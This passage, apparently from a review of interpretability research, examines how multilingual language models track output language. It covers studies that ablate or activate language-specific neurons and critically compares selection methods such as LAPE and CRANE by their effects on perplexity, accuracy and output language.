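If the middle layers are largely shared, the model has to keep track of the output language in some other way. Lindsey and colleagues found early features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that indicate the language of the context, including some that respond to an opening quotation mark in French text and others that respond to the beginning of a Chinese document. When the researchers replaced these features at the last token of the prompt with those for another language, the model gave the same answer in the new language.

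In the late layers of their models, Harrasse and colleagues found a few features that are active on 50 to 100% of the tokens in one language and appear to be the output end of this process. They traced influences backwards and found that these features get their information about the language largely from early features and the input tokens. When they switched off one language's late features and added those of another, the right word in the new language rose in the model's ranking, but it usually reached first place only with further changes or a carefully chosen intervention strength.

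These studies suggest that the model identifies the language in its early layers, carries that information past the shared computation and uses it in late layers to choose words. A late neuron may therefore carry out a choice of language that the model has already made, so the layers with the most language-specific neurons are not necessarily where the model makes that choice.

In both the small models and Llama, dominant languages had fewer of these highly active late features than other languages. This fits the idea that English is the model's default, as do LAPE's low counts for English.

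### Finding the answer but not the word

The late conversion can also fail. In Bafna and colleagues' translation task, the logit lens often showed the right answer in another language, but the final output was wrong. They calculated the share of all failures that were of this kind. If a model mistranslates 60 words out of 100, and an earlier layer had the right meaning for 36 of those 60, the share is 60%.

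The average share was 49.6% for Aya-23-8B and 59.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It was highest when the target language had little training data, reaching 91.1% in Llama for translation from Spanish into Marathi. In four language pairs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 found the right meaning about as often as the smaller model but produced the right word more often, so scale seems to help mostly with producing the word.

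These shares probably overstate how often the conversion itself fails. An earlier layer counts as successful if it shows the right word in any language except the source, but the final output has to be right in one particular language. The model may also not know the Marathi word, in which case a better mechanism for changing language would not help. These failures also differ from most language confusion, because for languages such as Marathi the model often did move away from the other language but then produced a wrong word.

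Models can also have trouble with the input language. When the source language was Telugu, which Aya does not officially support, Aya's earlier layers showed the right meaning for only 25% of words, compared with 85% for Spanish. Harrasse and colleagues saw a possible cause in their own models, where the tokeniser often split Arabic words into small pieces and the first layers, up to layer 3, mostly put them back together. Yet when they trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, the features that changed most were in the late layers, and these changes made words in that language more likely.

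## What does a model lose when these neurons are switched off?

Switching off the neurons selected for a language makes a model worse at predicting text in that language, and usually has much less effect on other languages. Researchers disagree about whether the model also becomes worse at understanding the language. Their results depend on how they select the neurons, what they replace the activations with, and how they measure the damage.

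### Zeroing a language's whole set

Tang and colleagues zeroed all of a language's LAPE neurons at once. The 1% of neurons they selected covers all seven languages, so each ablation affected a much smaller share. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, each language's set made up 0.22 to 0.27% of the neurons, except the English set, which was much smaller.

Zeroing one language's neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised perplexity mainly in that language. The test text came from Wikipedia and was written after September 2022, so neither Llama 2 nor BLOOM could have seen it in training. The same pattern appeared in BLOOM, Mistral and two smaller models, OPT and Phi-2. In a further test that varied the share of neurons selected, up to 10%, zeroing the French neurons raised French perplexity sharply, and Spanish was the only other language with a large rise.

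They then had the 70-billion-parameter model answer open questions, which GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10:

| Language of the question | Unaltered | Random neurons zeroed | Own neurons zeroed | Most harmful other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
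| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

In every language, performance fell most when that language's own neurons were zeroed, and zeroing random neurons made little difference. But the harm was less confined to the targeted language when measured by grades than by perplexity. On average, zeroing a language's neurons lowered the grade by 1.39 points in that language and by 0.63 in each of the others. Grades for French answers fell almost as much when the Spanish neurons were zeroed as when the French ones were.

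One possible reason is that errors accumulate when a model writes its own text. In a perplexity test, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, so one bad prediction doesn't affect the next. When the model generates an answer, each wrong word becomes part of the context for the words after it.

### What a random control can rule out

Zhao and colleagues reported a much larger loss. They switched off the units that parallel detection had found, about 0.13% of the total including attention units, and had two models, Vicuna and Mistral, summarise articles in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the word sequence a summary shares with a reference summary. Vicuna's average fell from 26.6 to 0.37 and Mistral's from 25.8 to 0.21. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units left the averages at 26.7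 and 25.7.

Zhao and colleagues report that the models no longer produced meaningful content. A score near zero doesn't confirm this by itself, since a good summary in the wrong language would also share almost no words with the reference.

The random control shows that the selected units matter, but not that they matter to one language in particular. Zhao and colleagues made the comparison only for the languages whose units they switched off, and parallel detection doesn't exclude units that every language needs. Performance in English may well have dropped too, as it did when they switched off only Vicuna's middle attention units.

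Losing a small set of weights shared across languages can ruin a model. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed individual weights instead of neurons. They first trained six models further on English, Chinese and French, and estimated each weight's importance by multiplying it by its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight affects the loss. They then zeroed the top 1% of the weights that were important in all three languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised perplexity on an English test set from 6.75 to about 3.8 million.

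Removing the weights that were especially important for one language did milder and more selective damage. The study is mainly about how well the models' activations predict brain responses in people listening to a story, but it also shows that a tiny set of components can be far more important than a random set without being specific to any one language. A study therefore has to measure the damage to other languages to tell whether the components it removed are language-specific or important in general.

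### The challenge from CRANE

Le and Li questioned whether models need the neurons that LAPE selects. They zeroed neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested it on a different set of multiple-choice questions in each language. The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would give 25%.

| Neurons zeroed | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
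| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | – |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.000 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.078 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.475 |
| Random, for English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.127 |
| Random, for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.153 |
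| Random, for Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.060 |

Zeroing the LAPE neurons hardly affects accuracy, and accuracy in Vietnamese rises by a point when the Vietnamese neurons are zeroed. Zeroing random neurons lowers accuracy more, perhaps because many of them are active in every language, while LAPE selects neurons that are inactive in most. Le and Li take this as support for their objection to activation statistics.

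Switching off the CRANE neurons lowers accuracy considerably, but not only in the intended language. Zeroing the Vietnamese set lowers Vietnamese accuracy by 14.9 points, English by 10.6 and Chinese by 6.5. Zeroing the Chinese set lowers accuracy more in Vietnamese and English than in Chinese, and zeroing random neurons lowers Chinese accuracy about twice as much as zeroing the Chinese set does.

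LangSpec-F1, the selectivity score that Le and Li introduced, combines two quantities. Let $\Delta_t$ be the drop in accuracy in the target language, $\Delta_o$ the largest drop in any other language and $S_t$ the target language's original accuracy. Improvements count as drops of zero. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\Delta_t}{\Delta_t + \Delta_o}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\Delta_t}{S_t}, \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

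For the Vietnamese set, precision is $0.149/(0.149 + 0.106) = 0.58$ and recall is $0.149/0.372 = 0.40$, which gives a score of 0.47.

A precision of 0.5 would mean that some other language lost as much accuracy as the target, so a precision of 0.58 shows only slight selectivity. The score makes the effect look more selective because recall is not adjusted for guessing. An ideal ablation that reduced Vietnamese to guessing and left the other languages intact would have a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.33, for a score of 0.49. The CRANE set scores almost as high, although switching it off also removes half of the model's advantage over guessing in English.

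Part of its score comes from Vietnamese accuracy falling below 25%. On Belebele's 900 Vietnamese questions, the model answered about 24 fewer correctly than guessing would on average. The shortfall could be chance, or the damaged model may pick certain wrong answers more often. It can't be a further loss of understanding, because guessing alone would still get about a quarter right.

Le and Li also had GPT-4o grade answers to open questions. By this measure the Vietnamese neurons were not selective, since zeroing them lowered the grade by 0.21 points in Vietnamese, 0.67 in Chinese and 1.10 in English. The original Vietnamese grade was only 1.93 out of 10, so it had little room to fall.

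Le and Li then zeroed the same neurons in Llama 2's chat version, which answers open questions much better than the base model. Zeroing the Vietnamese set now lowered the grade by 2.07 points in Vietnamese, 1.31 in Chinese and 0.07 in English. The set's precision on the multiple-choice tests rose to 0.80, so it was more selective in the chat model than in the base model. The English set did not become more selective, and zeroing it lowered English grades by 2.04 points and Vietnamese grades by 3.77. The chat results have no random control, so it's unclear how much of this damage would have come from zeroing a random set of the same size.

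CRANE finds neurons that the model needs, but the evidence that it needs them for one particular language is mixed. The evidence is strongest for Vietnamese and weakest for Chinese.

### How perplexity can rise while accuracy holds

In the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, zeroing LAPE neurons raises perplexity in the target language but leaves multiple-choice accuracy almost unchanged. Both can happen because perplexity depends on the probability of every token, while a multiple-choice answer depends only on which option scores highest.

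Suppose a model scores each option by the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The right answer has a score of −12 and the best wrong one −14, and both are five tokens long. If an ablation lowers each token's log-probability by 1.2, the scores fall to −18 and −20. The perplexity of the right answer more than triples, from 11 to 37, but the model still chooses it.

A model can also start getting a question wrong even though its understanding of the question has not changed. If the wrong option were only three tokens long, its score would fall from −14 to −17.6, and it would now beat the right answer. Accuracy can therefore underestimate the damage to a model's language or overestimate the damage to its understanding.

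Many multiple-choice tests avoid the problem with length by having the model choose a letter, but then the model hardly has to produce the language. Neurons near the output that raise the probability of Vietnamese words have little effect when the answer is "B", even if the model needs them to write a Vietnamese sentence.

### Newer models and a different replacement value

In newer models, LAPE neurons do affect accuracy. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested Llama-3.1-8B on Belebele in seven languages and on MGSM, a set of school maths problems that the model has to solve step by step, in five. It used mean-patching instead of zeroing. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in points, with a minus sign for a gain:

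| Selection method | Belebele, target language | Belebele, other languages | MGSM, target language | MGSM, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE | 2.75 | 0.07 | 6.96 | 0.88 |
| Three-way split, language-specific | 1.22 | −0.02 | 4.40 | 0.30 |
| Distribution-aware, single-language | 4.94 | −0.02 | 9.44 | 0.18 |

The unaltered model answered 47.0% of the Belebele questions correctly, so patching the distribution-aware neurons removed 22% of its advantage over guessing. No other language lost more than 2.4 points in any of these ablations. The effect is much more selective than any in CRANE's results, but also smaller.

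Switching off the neurons that LAPE identifies as Vietnamese lowers Llama-3.1-8B's score on the Vietnamese part of Belebele by 4.56 points. Llama 2's score on the same test rose by a point when its own Vietnamese neurons were switched off, but it was only 12 points above guessing, so its score had less room to fall. The two studies also used different interventions, and the choice can matter. In Llama-3.1-8B, mean-patching the Vietnamese LAPE neurons raises the loss more than twice as much as zeroing them.

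The averages don't show how much the drops in score differed between languages. Patching the distribution-aware English neurons lowered scores by 6.56 points on Belebele and 12 on MGSM, compared with 0.33 and 0.40 for LAPE's. For Chinese, LAPE's neurons had the larger effect, because these tests did not patch the neurons that Chinese shares with Japanese. The largest drop, 23.6 points on MGSM, came from patching LAPE's 871 Japanese neurons. Patching the 247 in the distribution-aware set lowered the score by 15.2 points.

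The drop in Belebele accuracy also understates how many answers changed. Across the seven languages, patching the distribution-aware neurons turned 612 of 6,300 answers from right to wrong and 301 from wrong to right, a net loss of 311, which is the 4.94-point drop in the table. The study scored each option by the total log-probability of its tokens, so the length effect described above could occur here. That effect can't explain the even larger losses on MGSM, which has no answer options.

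The increase in loss on Wikipedia text per patched neuron, averaged over the seven languages, was 4.9 times as large for the distribution-aware neurons as for LAPE's. Patching a whole distribution-aware set raised the loss in its language about twice as much as patching the LAPE set, although the distribution-aware sets had about two-thirds as many neurons in total.

The advantage depends heavily on mean-patching, as the rises in loss show:

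| Language | LAPE, zeroed | LAPE, mean-patched | Distribution-aware, zeroed | Distribution-aware, mean-patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 0.280 | 0.332 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| French | 0.121 | 0.141 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Indonesian | 0.239 | 0.336 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 1.724 | 2.169 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
| Spanish | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
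| Vietnamese | 0.406 | 0.918 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Average | 0.406 | 0.568 | 0.373 | 1.198 |

When both sets are zeroed, losing the LAPE neurons does slightly more damage in total, and the distribution-aware neurons' advantage per neuron falls from 4.9 to about 2.4.

Mean-patching the paper's Spanish neurons raises the loss eleven times as much as zeroing them, although the paper describes the two methods as similar for every language but English. The gap is surprising because these neurons' average activation is 1.17 on Spanish and −0.01 on the other languages, so for a typical neuron the replacement value is close to zero anyway. The extra loss probably comes from a minority of neurons whose average on other languages is far from zero.

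As with the English neurons, mean-patching can therefore both remove a language's signal and add a signal that the text is *not* in that language. In that case, a large rise in loss shows that the model is sensitive to the neuron's value, but not that it relied on the neuron being active. Zeroing the neuron tests more directly what the model loses without it, though zero can also be an unusual value for a neuron.

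The results hold beyond the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, patching the distribution-aware English neurons raised the loss by 1.49, compared with 0.23 for LAPE's. The distribution-aware sets contained fewer than half as many neurons overall. In Aya-23-8B, patching the distribution-aware neurons raised the loss by an average of 1.57 in the target language and 0.006 in the others, while patching LAPE's raised it by 0.28 in the target language.

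### Moving random neurons just as far

The distribution-aware neurons might do more damage under mean-patching only because it moves them further than it moves other neurons.

To test this, the study patched random neurons that neither LAPE nor the distribution-aware method had selected. For each language, it took the same number of random neurons from the same layers. It shifted each one away from its average on that language by as many standard deviations as the matching selected neuron, typically about two.

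Switching off the random neurons raised the loss on the target language by 0.013 on average, about 1% of the 1.198 increase from switching off the selected neurons. It raised the loss on other languages by the same amount, while switching off the selected neurons raised it by only 0.006. The contrast was similar in SmolLM3-3B, where the loss rose by 0.010 for random neurons and 1.395 for selected ones.

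This is a much better control than switching off random neurons, because it changes which neurons are disturbed but not by how much. Without it, the damage per neuron could simply reflect how far each neuron's activation moved.

However, the control doesn't equalise the neurons' effects on the residual stream. A shift of two standard deviations can be large for one neuron and small for another, and its effect also depends on the neuron's linear input and the length of its output row. The selected neurons may simply have more influence on the stream.

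These neurons may also push the residual stream in similar directions, whereas the effects of randomly chosen neurons largely cancel out. If 780 neurons each move the stream by one unit, together they move it 780 units when they all push the same way, but only about 28 when their directions are random. A shared direction would mean that the neurons act together as a signal for the language.

### Which kinds of text have their own neurons

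Armstrong and colleagues asked why languages have separable neurons, and compared languages with school subjects. For both, they measured what share of a neuron's total activation came from each of four kinds of text. A neuron with no preference would get 25% from each.

Between 0.65% and 1.14% of the neurons in each of the three models had a share above 60% for English, Spanish, Chinese or computer code. None of the 939,008 neurons passed that threshold for mathematics and physics, biomedicine, the humanities, or elementary science. A simple classifier could still identify the subject from the model's activations more than 85% of the time, so the models represent the subject of a question without having neurons dedicated to it.

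They then zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each kind of text and subtracted the change in loss from zeroing an equal number of random neurons. Loss on the targeted kind of text rose by an average of 1.82 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.19 in Llama-3.2-3B and 3.37 in Mistral-7B. On the other three kinds, the average change was at most 0.06.

The extreme case was Chinese in Mistral-7B, where zeroing 9,175 neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58, which multiplies perplexity by more than 5,000, but raised the loss on English by just 0.013. Zeroing only 2,293 neurons raised the Chinese loss by 6.09.

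This can be reconciled with the finding that only 27 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are specific to Chinese and that patching them does almost nothing. Armstrong and colleagues did not include Japanese, so neurons that the two languages share would count as Chinese. For each language, they also zeroed roughly ten times as large a share of the model as Tang and colleagues did, which explains at least part of the difference in damage they stress when comparing their results with LAPE's.

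The damage rose with model size, so Armstrong and colleagues conclude that larger models depend more on their language neurons. But the three models come from different companies and were trained on different data, so size is only one possible cause.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested whether the models could still solve English maths problems. Compared with zeroing random neurons, zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered it by at most 4 points, which is within the noise for 150 problems. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, accuracy fell by 13.3 points without the English neurons and by 10 points without the Chinese ones. They attribute the Chinese result to mathematical content in the model's Chinese training text, but they only presume that it was there.

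They explain the contrast between languages and subjects by proposing that separable neurons form where the training data uses separate sets of tokens. Training on Chinese text mostly adjusts weights that respond to Chinese tokens and leaves those used for English alone. Biology and physics questions use largely the same English words, so training on either adjusts many of the same weights.

This is plausible and fits the extensive sharing between Swedish and Danish, but the study did not train any models to test it. Comparing Spanish with French or Portuguese, which share many word pieces with it, would have been a simple check.

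The ablations also exaggerate the contrast between languages and subjects, because Armstrong and colleagues measured damage to languages by loss and to subjects by multiple-choice accuracy. Switching off a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 points in that subject and by 3 to 8 points in the others. They conclude from this ratio, at most 2.4, that subjects lack separate neurons. CRANE's Vietnamese set has a ratio of 1.9 by the same calculation. The same neurons might look separable by one measure and not by the other.

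Within a language, the effect of switching off neurons also depends on the kind of text. Namazifard and Galke found that zeroing neurons selected on cultural texts raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on such texts more than zeroing language-specific neurons did. A set selected on encyclopedia articles may therefore miss neurons that the model needs for other writing in the same language.

Evidence from shuffled text suggests that the neurons most important to a model respond more to a language's written form than to its grammar. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compares neurons selected on ordinary and shuffled text in Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B. Neurons selected on both can't depend much on order. Zeroing them did far more damage than zeroing an equal number of random neurons, and in Hindi it left the model unable to put word pieces together properly.

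Zeroing the neurons that appeared only with ordinary text, and so presumably respond to order, had much less effect. Zeroing the English and French ones lowered perplexity, so the model predicted those languages slightly better without them.

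## Can activating these neurons change the language a model writes in?

Activating neurons specific to one language can make a model write in that language, even when the prompt is in another. The success rate ranges from almost always to almost never, depending on the model, the languages and the exact intervention. Making a model switch from English to another language is often the hardest.

### The interventions step by step

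Researchers first choose neurons by a criterion such as LAPE and record each neuron's typical activation $b_j$ on text in the target language. Kojima and colleagues use the median, and Tang and colleagues use the mean. Then, while the model writes, the researchers overwrite the neuron's activation $a_j$ with $b_j$ at every token position.

The table gives the new value for a neuron with $b_j = 0.5$, which is about the average for LAPE's Japanese neurons on Japanese text in Llama-3.1-8B:

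| Intervention | New activation | Neuron at 0, text in English | Neuron at 0.6, text in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | $b_j$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Add | $a_j + b_j$ | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Multiply by 3 | $3a_j$ | 0 | 1.8 |

Replacing and adding have the same effect on a silent neuron, while multiplying can't activate it. Once the model has started writing Japanese and the neuron fires by itself, replacing holds its activation at 0.5 on every token, whereas adding roughly doubles the activation and keeps its variation from token to token.

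Researchers often switch off the source language's neurons at the same time, usually by setting them to zero.

In gated models, most of these studies change the gate and leave the linear input alone. If $g_j$ is the gate's value and $u_j$ the linear input, the intervention adds this to the residual stream:

$$(\tilde g_j - g_j)\,u_j\,v_j$$

Because the linear input can be negative, opening the gate of a "Japanese" neuron doesn't push the model in one fixed direction.

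Tang and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in Spanish how to improve one's time management, while setting its Spanish neurons to zero and raising its Chinese neurons to their average activation on Chinese text. The model answered with a list of sensible tips in fluent Chinese, except for the first word, which was the English "Time".

### Writing from nothing, and translating

Kojima and colleagues had three models each write 100 texts per setting, starting from only the start-of-text marker. They fixed the 1,000 highest-ranked and 1,000 lowest-ranked units for the target language at their median activations for that language. Averaged over six languages, the share of texts in the target language rose from 9% to 88% in the smallest XGLM, from 12% to 93% in a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM, and from 15% to only 36% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

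Those averages include English, which Llama 2 writes most of the time anyway. Separating it out makes the gap larger:

| Model | English | Average of the other five languages | Share of units changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM, 564 million parameters | 40% → 89% | 3% → 88% | 0.90% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 37% → 88% | 7% → 94% | 0.45% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 83% → 89% | 1% → 25% | 0.15% |

One likely reason is that Llama 2's training text is overwhelmingly English, so activating the units has to overcome a much stronger tendency to write in English. Another is that 2,000 units make up one-sixth as large a share of Llama 2 as of the small XGLM.

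Neither can be the whole explanation, because the order of the models reverses when they are given text to translate. Kojima and colleagues asked for a translation from English "into a target language" without saying which. Unaltered, Llama 2 mostly repeated the English sentence. When they set the same number of units for a particular language, Llama 2 wrote in that language in 58% of its outputs on FLORES sentences for French, 58% for Japanese, 66% for German, 76% for Chinese and 77% for Spanish. Without the change, none of these figures was above 4%. With the German units set, it translated a sentence about Machu Picchu correctly, beginning "Machu Picchu besteht aus drei Hauptstrukturen". BLOOM's figures ranged from 2 to 56%. XGLM's were 38% for German and at most 3% for the other languages, and it tended to write just the word "Deutsch" when its German units were set.

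The prompt probably helps change the output language in Llama 2. A request for a translation from English already makes a language other than English more likely, so activating the neurons only has to determine which one. With no prompt, activating them also has to make English less likely. Kojima and colleagues didn't test this.

Llama 2 usually writes in the language the prompt asks for, even when units for another language are activated. When the prompt asked for German, the model complied in 96% of cases, and activating its Spanish, French, Japanese or Chinese units changed the language in at most 3%. Activating the German units raised German to 99% but made the translations worse. Their BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 32.8 to 24.4. The one exception was when the prompt asked for Japanese,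 where activating the Chinese units turned 96% of the translations into Chinese. Kojima and colleagues point out that Chinese and Japanese share more units than other pairs in this model.

The lowest-ranked units matter a good deal. Setting only BLOOM's top 1,000 units for Chinese left the share of unprompted texts in Chinese at 1%, while setting only the bottom 1,000 raised it to 89%. For German, the top units alone produced a share of 60% and the bottom units alone produced none. So selecting a language can depend partly on suppressing units that are normally more active on other languages.

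Setting more units helps at first, but the text starts to degrade somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 units from each end of the ranking, and it collapses with more.

### When the question is already in the target language

Tang and colleagues tried an easier case. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 often answers in English when someone asks it a question in another language, so they raised the neurons of the question's own language to their average. GPT-4 again graded the answers:

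| Language | Language accuracy, unaltered | Language accuracy, steered | Grade, unaltered | Grade, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.87 | 0.99 | 4.30 | 4.57 |
| French | 0.73 | 0.90 | 4.19 | 4.35 |
| Spanish | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3.51 | 4.02 |
| Vietnamese | 0.60 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 3.57 |
| Indonesian | 0.40 | 0.99 | 4.16 | 4.28 |
| Japanese | 0.79 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 2.91 |

Average language accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.96. The change was largest for Indonesian, where the model had answered in the right language only 40% of the time.

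The grades barely moved, although the Indonesian grade should have risen a lot if GPT-4 had marked down answers in the wrong language. Either GPT-4 mostly ignored the language, or the new Indonesian answers had weaker content, which offset the gain from being in the right language. The Vietnamese grade fell slightly even though many more answers were in Vietnamese.

These results show that activating the neurons can make a model write in the target language when the context already favours that language. They provide less evidence about whether activating the neurons could override the context.

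### Overriding the language of the question

*Language Arithmetics* tests that directly on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers took six short questions, such as "What is your favorite color?", in 21 languages and tried to make the model answer in a different language from the question. One successful case is a German question about how the model is today, which it answered in Japanese with 今日は元気です ("I'm well today"). The success rates below cover all the languages:

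| Intervention on the target's neurons | Source language's neurons | Success, 1% of neurons selected | Success, 5% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with the average | Unchanged | 23.1% | 32.8% |
| Replace with the average | Set to zero | 35.7% | 42.8% |
| Add the average | Unchanged | 30.5% | 43.3% |
| Add the average | Set to zero | 42.3% | 55.4% |

Switching off the source language improves results by about 10 to 13 points in every comparison, and adding scores 7 to 13 points higher than replacing. According to the paper, adding works better because it disturbs the model's internal representations less.

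That may be right, but adding also raises the neurons' activation more than replacing does. Once the model has written a few words of Japanese, its Japanese neurons are already active, and adding increases their activation further. The paper doesn't include a fair test, which would compare adding with replacement by a larger value, such as twice the average.

Languages with a lot of training data, such as Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German, were the easiest to force. Languages that probably had little gave inconsistent results. A shortage of neurons doesn't explain this, because with 5% selected, Korean has fewer neurons than any other language in the test except English, and Tibetan has the most. The paper suggests that the model may represent languages less distinctly when it has seen little of them, in which case their neurons' average activations would work poorly for producing them.

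The test has only six questions, so a single answer changes the success rate for a pair of languages by 17 percentage points. The paper leaves the quality of forced answers for later work.

### How strongly to activate them

The values themselves have had one systematic comparison, in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*. It selected LAPE neurons for 18 languages and compared these settings:

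- **Patched maximum or median.** The neuron's activation, averaged over each sentence of a target-language corpus, gives one number per sentence. The setting is the highest or the middle one of these numbers.
- **Maximum within the current sentence.** The neuron's highest activation on the sentence the model is processing, which either replaces its activation or adds to it.
- **Zero or the 10th percentile.** These served as a comparison, since they should switch the neuron off.

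To choose among them, the researchers used facts such as "Dublin is the capital city of Ireland", with the last word in 15 of the languages. Let $\delta$ be the log-probability of the answer in the target language minus that of the answer in the sentence's own language:

$$\delta = \log p(\text{answer}_{\text{target}}) - \log p(\text{answer}_{\text{source}})$$

Their Language Steering Shift is the share of facts for which the intervention raises $\delta$. In three small models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, the patched maximum scored 92% on average and the patched median 91%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The settings taken from the current sentence did clearly worse. For steering from Indonesian to Tamil, the patched maximum scored 100% in all three models, while the current sentence's maximum scored only 1% in two of them. This makes sense because Tamil neurons hardly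 fire on an Indonesian sentence, so even their highest value there is small.

A fact can count as a success even if the model still prefers the English name, so a score of 92% does not mean that the model writes in the target language 92% of the time. Suppose the log-probability of "Ireland" is −1 and that of its Chinese name is −12, so $\delta$ is −11. If the intervention changes them to −3 and −13, $\delta$ rises to −10 and the fact counts as a success, but "Ireland" is still about 22,000 times as probable as the Chinese name.

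The comparison settings show that a small change can be enough to score well. Setting the *English* neurons to zero on Indonesian sentences shifted the answers towards English for 84% of the facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 99% in SeaLLMs-v3-1.5B and 100% in Gemma2-2B. A plausible explanation is that these neurons' activations are slightly below zero on Indonesian text, so setting them to zero raises them slightly, and the score counts any increase. Setting them to their 10th-percentile value, which is lower, reduced the three scores to between 5% and 34%.

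The same study's translation test addresses this question more directly. The models translated from English with a prompt that didn't name the target language. Steering with the patched maximum raised the BLEU score for Indonesian from 0.5 to 26.9 in SeaLLMs-v3-7B, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, so the model must have switched to Indonesian in many cases. But in Gemma2-2B, where the Russian neurons had shifted every fact from Indonesian towards Russian, the BLEU score for Russian stayed at 0.4, compared with 13.7 when the prompt names Russian. With steering, the model either didn't switch to Russian or wrote something that wasn't a translation.

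The researchers also amplified these neurons one layer at a time in Gemma2-2B, which has 26 layers. The shift was greatest at layer 19 and generally high from layer 15 until just before the last layer. The first few layers had a weaker effect, and many middle layers scored zero. A layer with no neurons for a language necessarily scores zero, because there is nothing to amplify, so the results may partly reflect how many of these neurons each layer has rather than a stronger effect from the late ones.

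### Removing the dominant languages one after another

*Language Arithmetics* also asks what a model writes when it can't use its preferred language. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B 70 questions in English and switched off the neurons of one major language after another:

| Neurons switched off | Languages that appeared instead |
|---|---|
| English | In a few cases Spanish, French or Russian |
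| English and French | Mainly Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic |
| Spanish, Italian and Portuguese as well | Russian, Arabic and Chinese |
| German, Russian and Arabic as well | Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese |

Some answers in English, Spanish and French persisted to the end. Mistral-Nemo behaved similarly, with a slightly different order.

The paper describes this as a fallback mechanism, in which the model turns to the next most probable language. The order of the languages is suggestive, but the intervention did more than remove the neurons' contribution. Setting the neurons to zero did not have the desired effect, so the researchers set them to −1 in Llama and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. Llama's gates use the Swish function, which never goes below about −0.28, so its neurons can't reach −1 by themselves. At these negative values, the neurons subtract what they would normally add,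 which pushes the model away from the language.

Shared neurons may also affect the order. Switching off the French neurons also switches off some that Spanish and Italian use, which gives Russian an advantage. But this can't fully explain the order, since the Chinese neurons stayed on through all four steps and Chinese appeared only in the third.

### Into English and out of it

Zeroing the English neurons may have failed because LAPE selects the wrong ones for this purpose. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, from September 2026, divides the English neurons it finds in Llama-3.1-8B into those with positive and those with negative average activation on English text. It then tests each group in both directions, with results that differ by direction.

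To switch the model's output from English to French, the researchers set the English neurons to their average activation on other languages and the French neurons to their average on French. English neurons that are positive on English therefore go down, while those that are negative on English usually go up, because most of them are more active on other languages. To switch from French to English, they set the French neurons to their average on languages other than French and the English neurons to their average on English. The English neurons that are positive on English then go up, and the negative ones go down. The researchers did the same with LAPE's neurons, except that they set the source language's neurons to zero.

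They ran this between English and six other languages, with 400 text samples per language. The table shows language accuracy:

| English neurons changed | From English to another language | From another language to English |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE's 61 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 68 with a positive average on English | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| All with a negative average on English | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| The 68 highest-ranked of these | 0.76 | 0.43 |

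Turning down the neurons that are active on English rarely makes the model stop writing in English, but turning up the neurons that are normally low on English does. Turning up just 68 of them works as well as turning up the whole group. This fits the idea that these neurons signal "not English", and the model apparently uses the target language's neurons only when that signal is present.

The few successes with the positive group were all in Chinese (accuracy 0.39) and Japanese (0.49). Accuracy was zero for French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian, which share the Latin alphabet with English.

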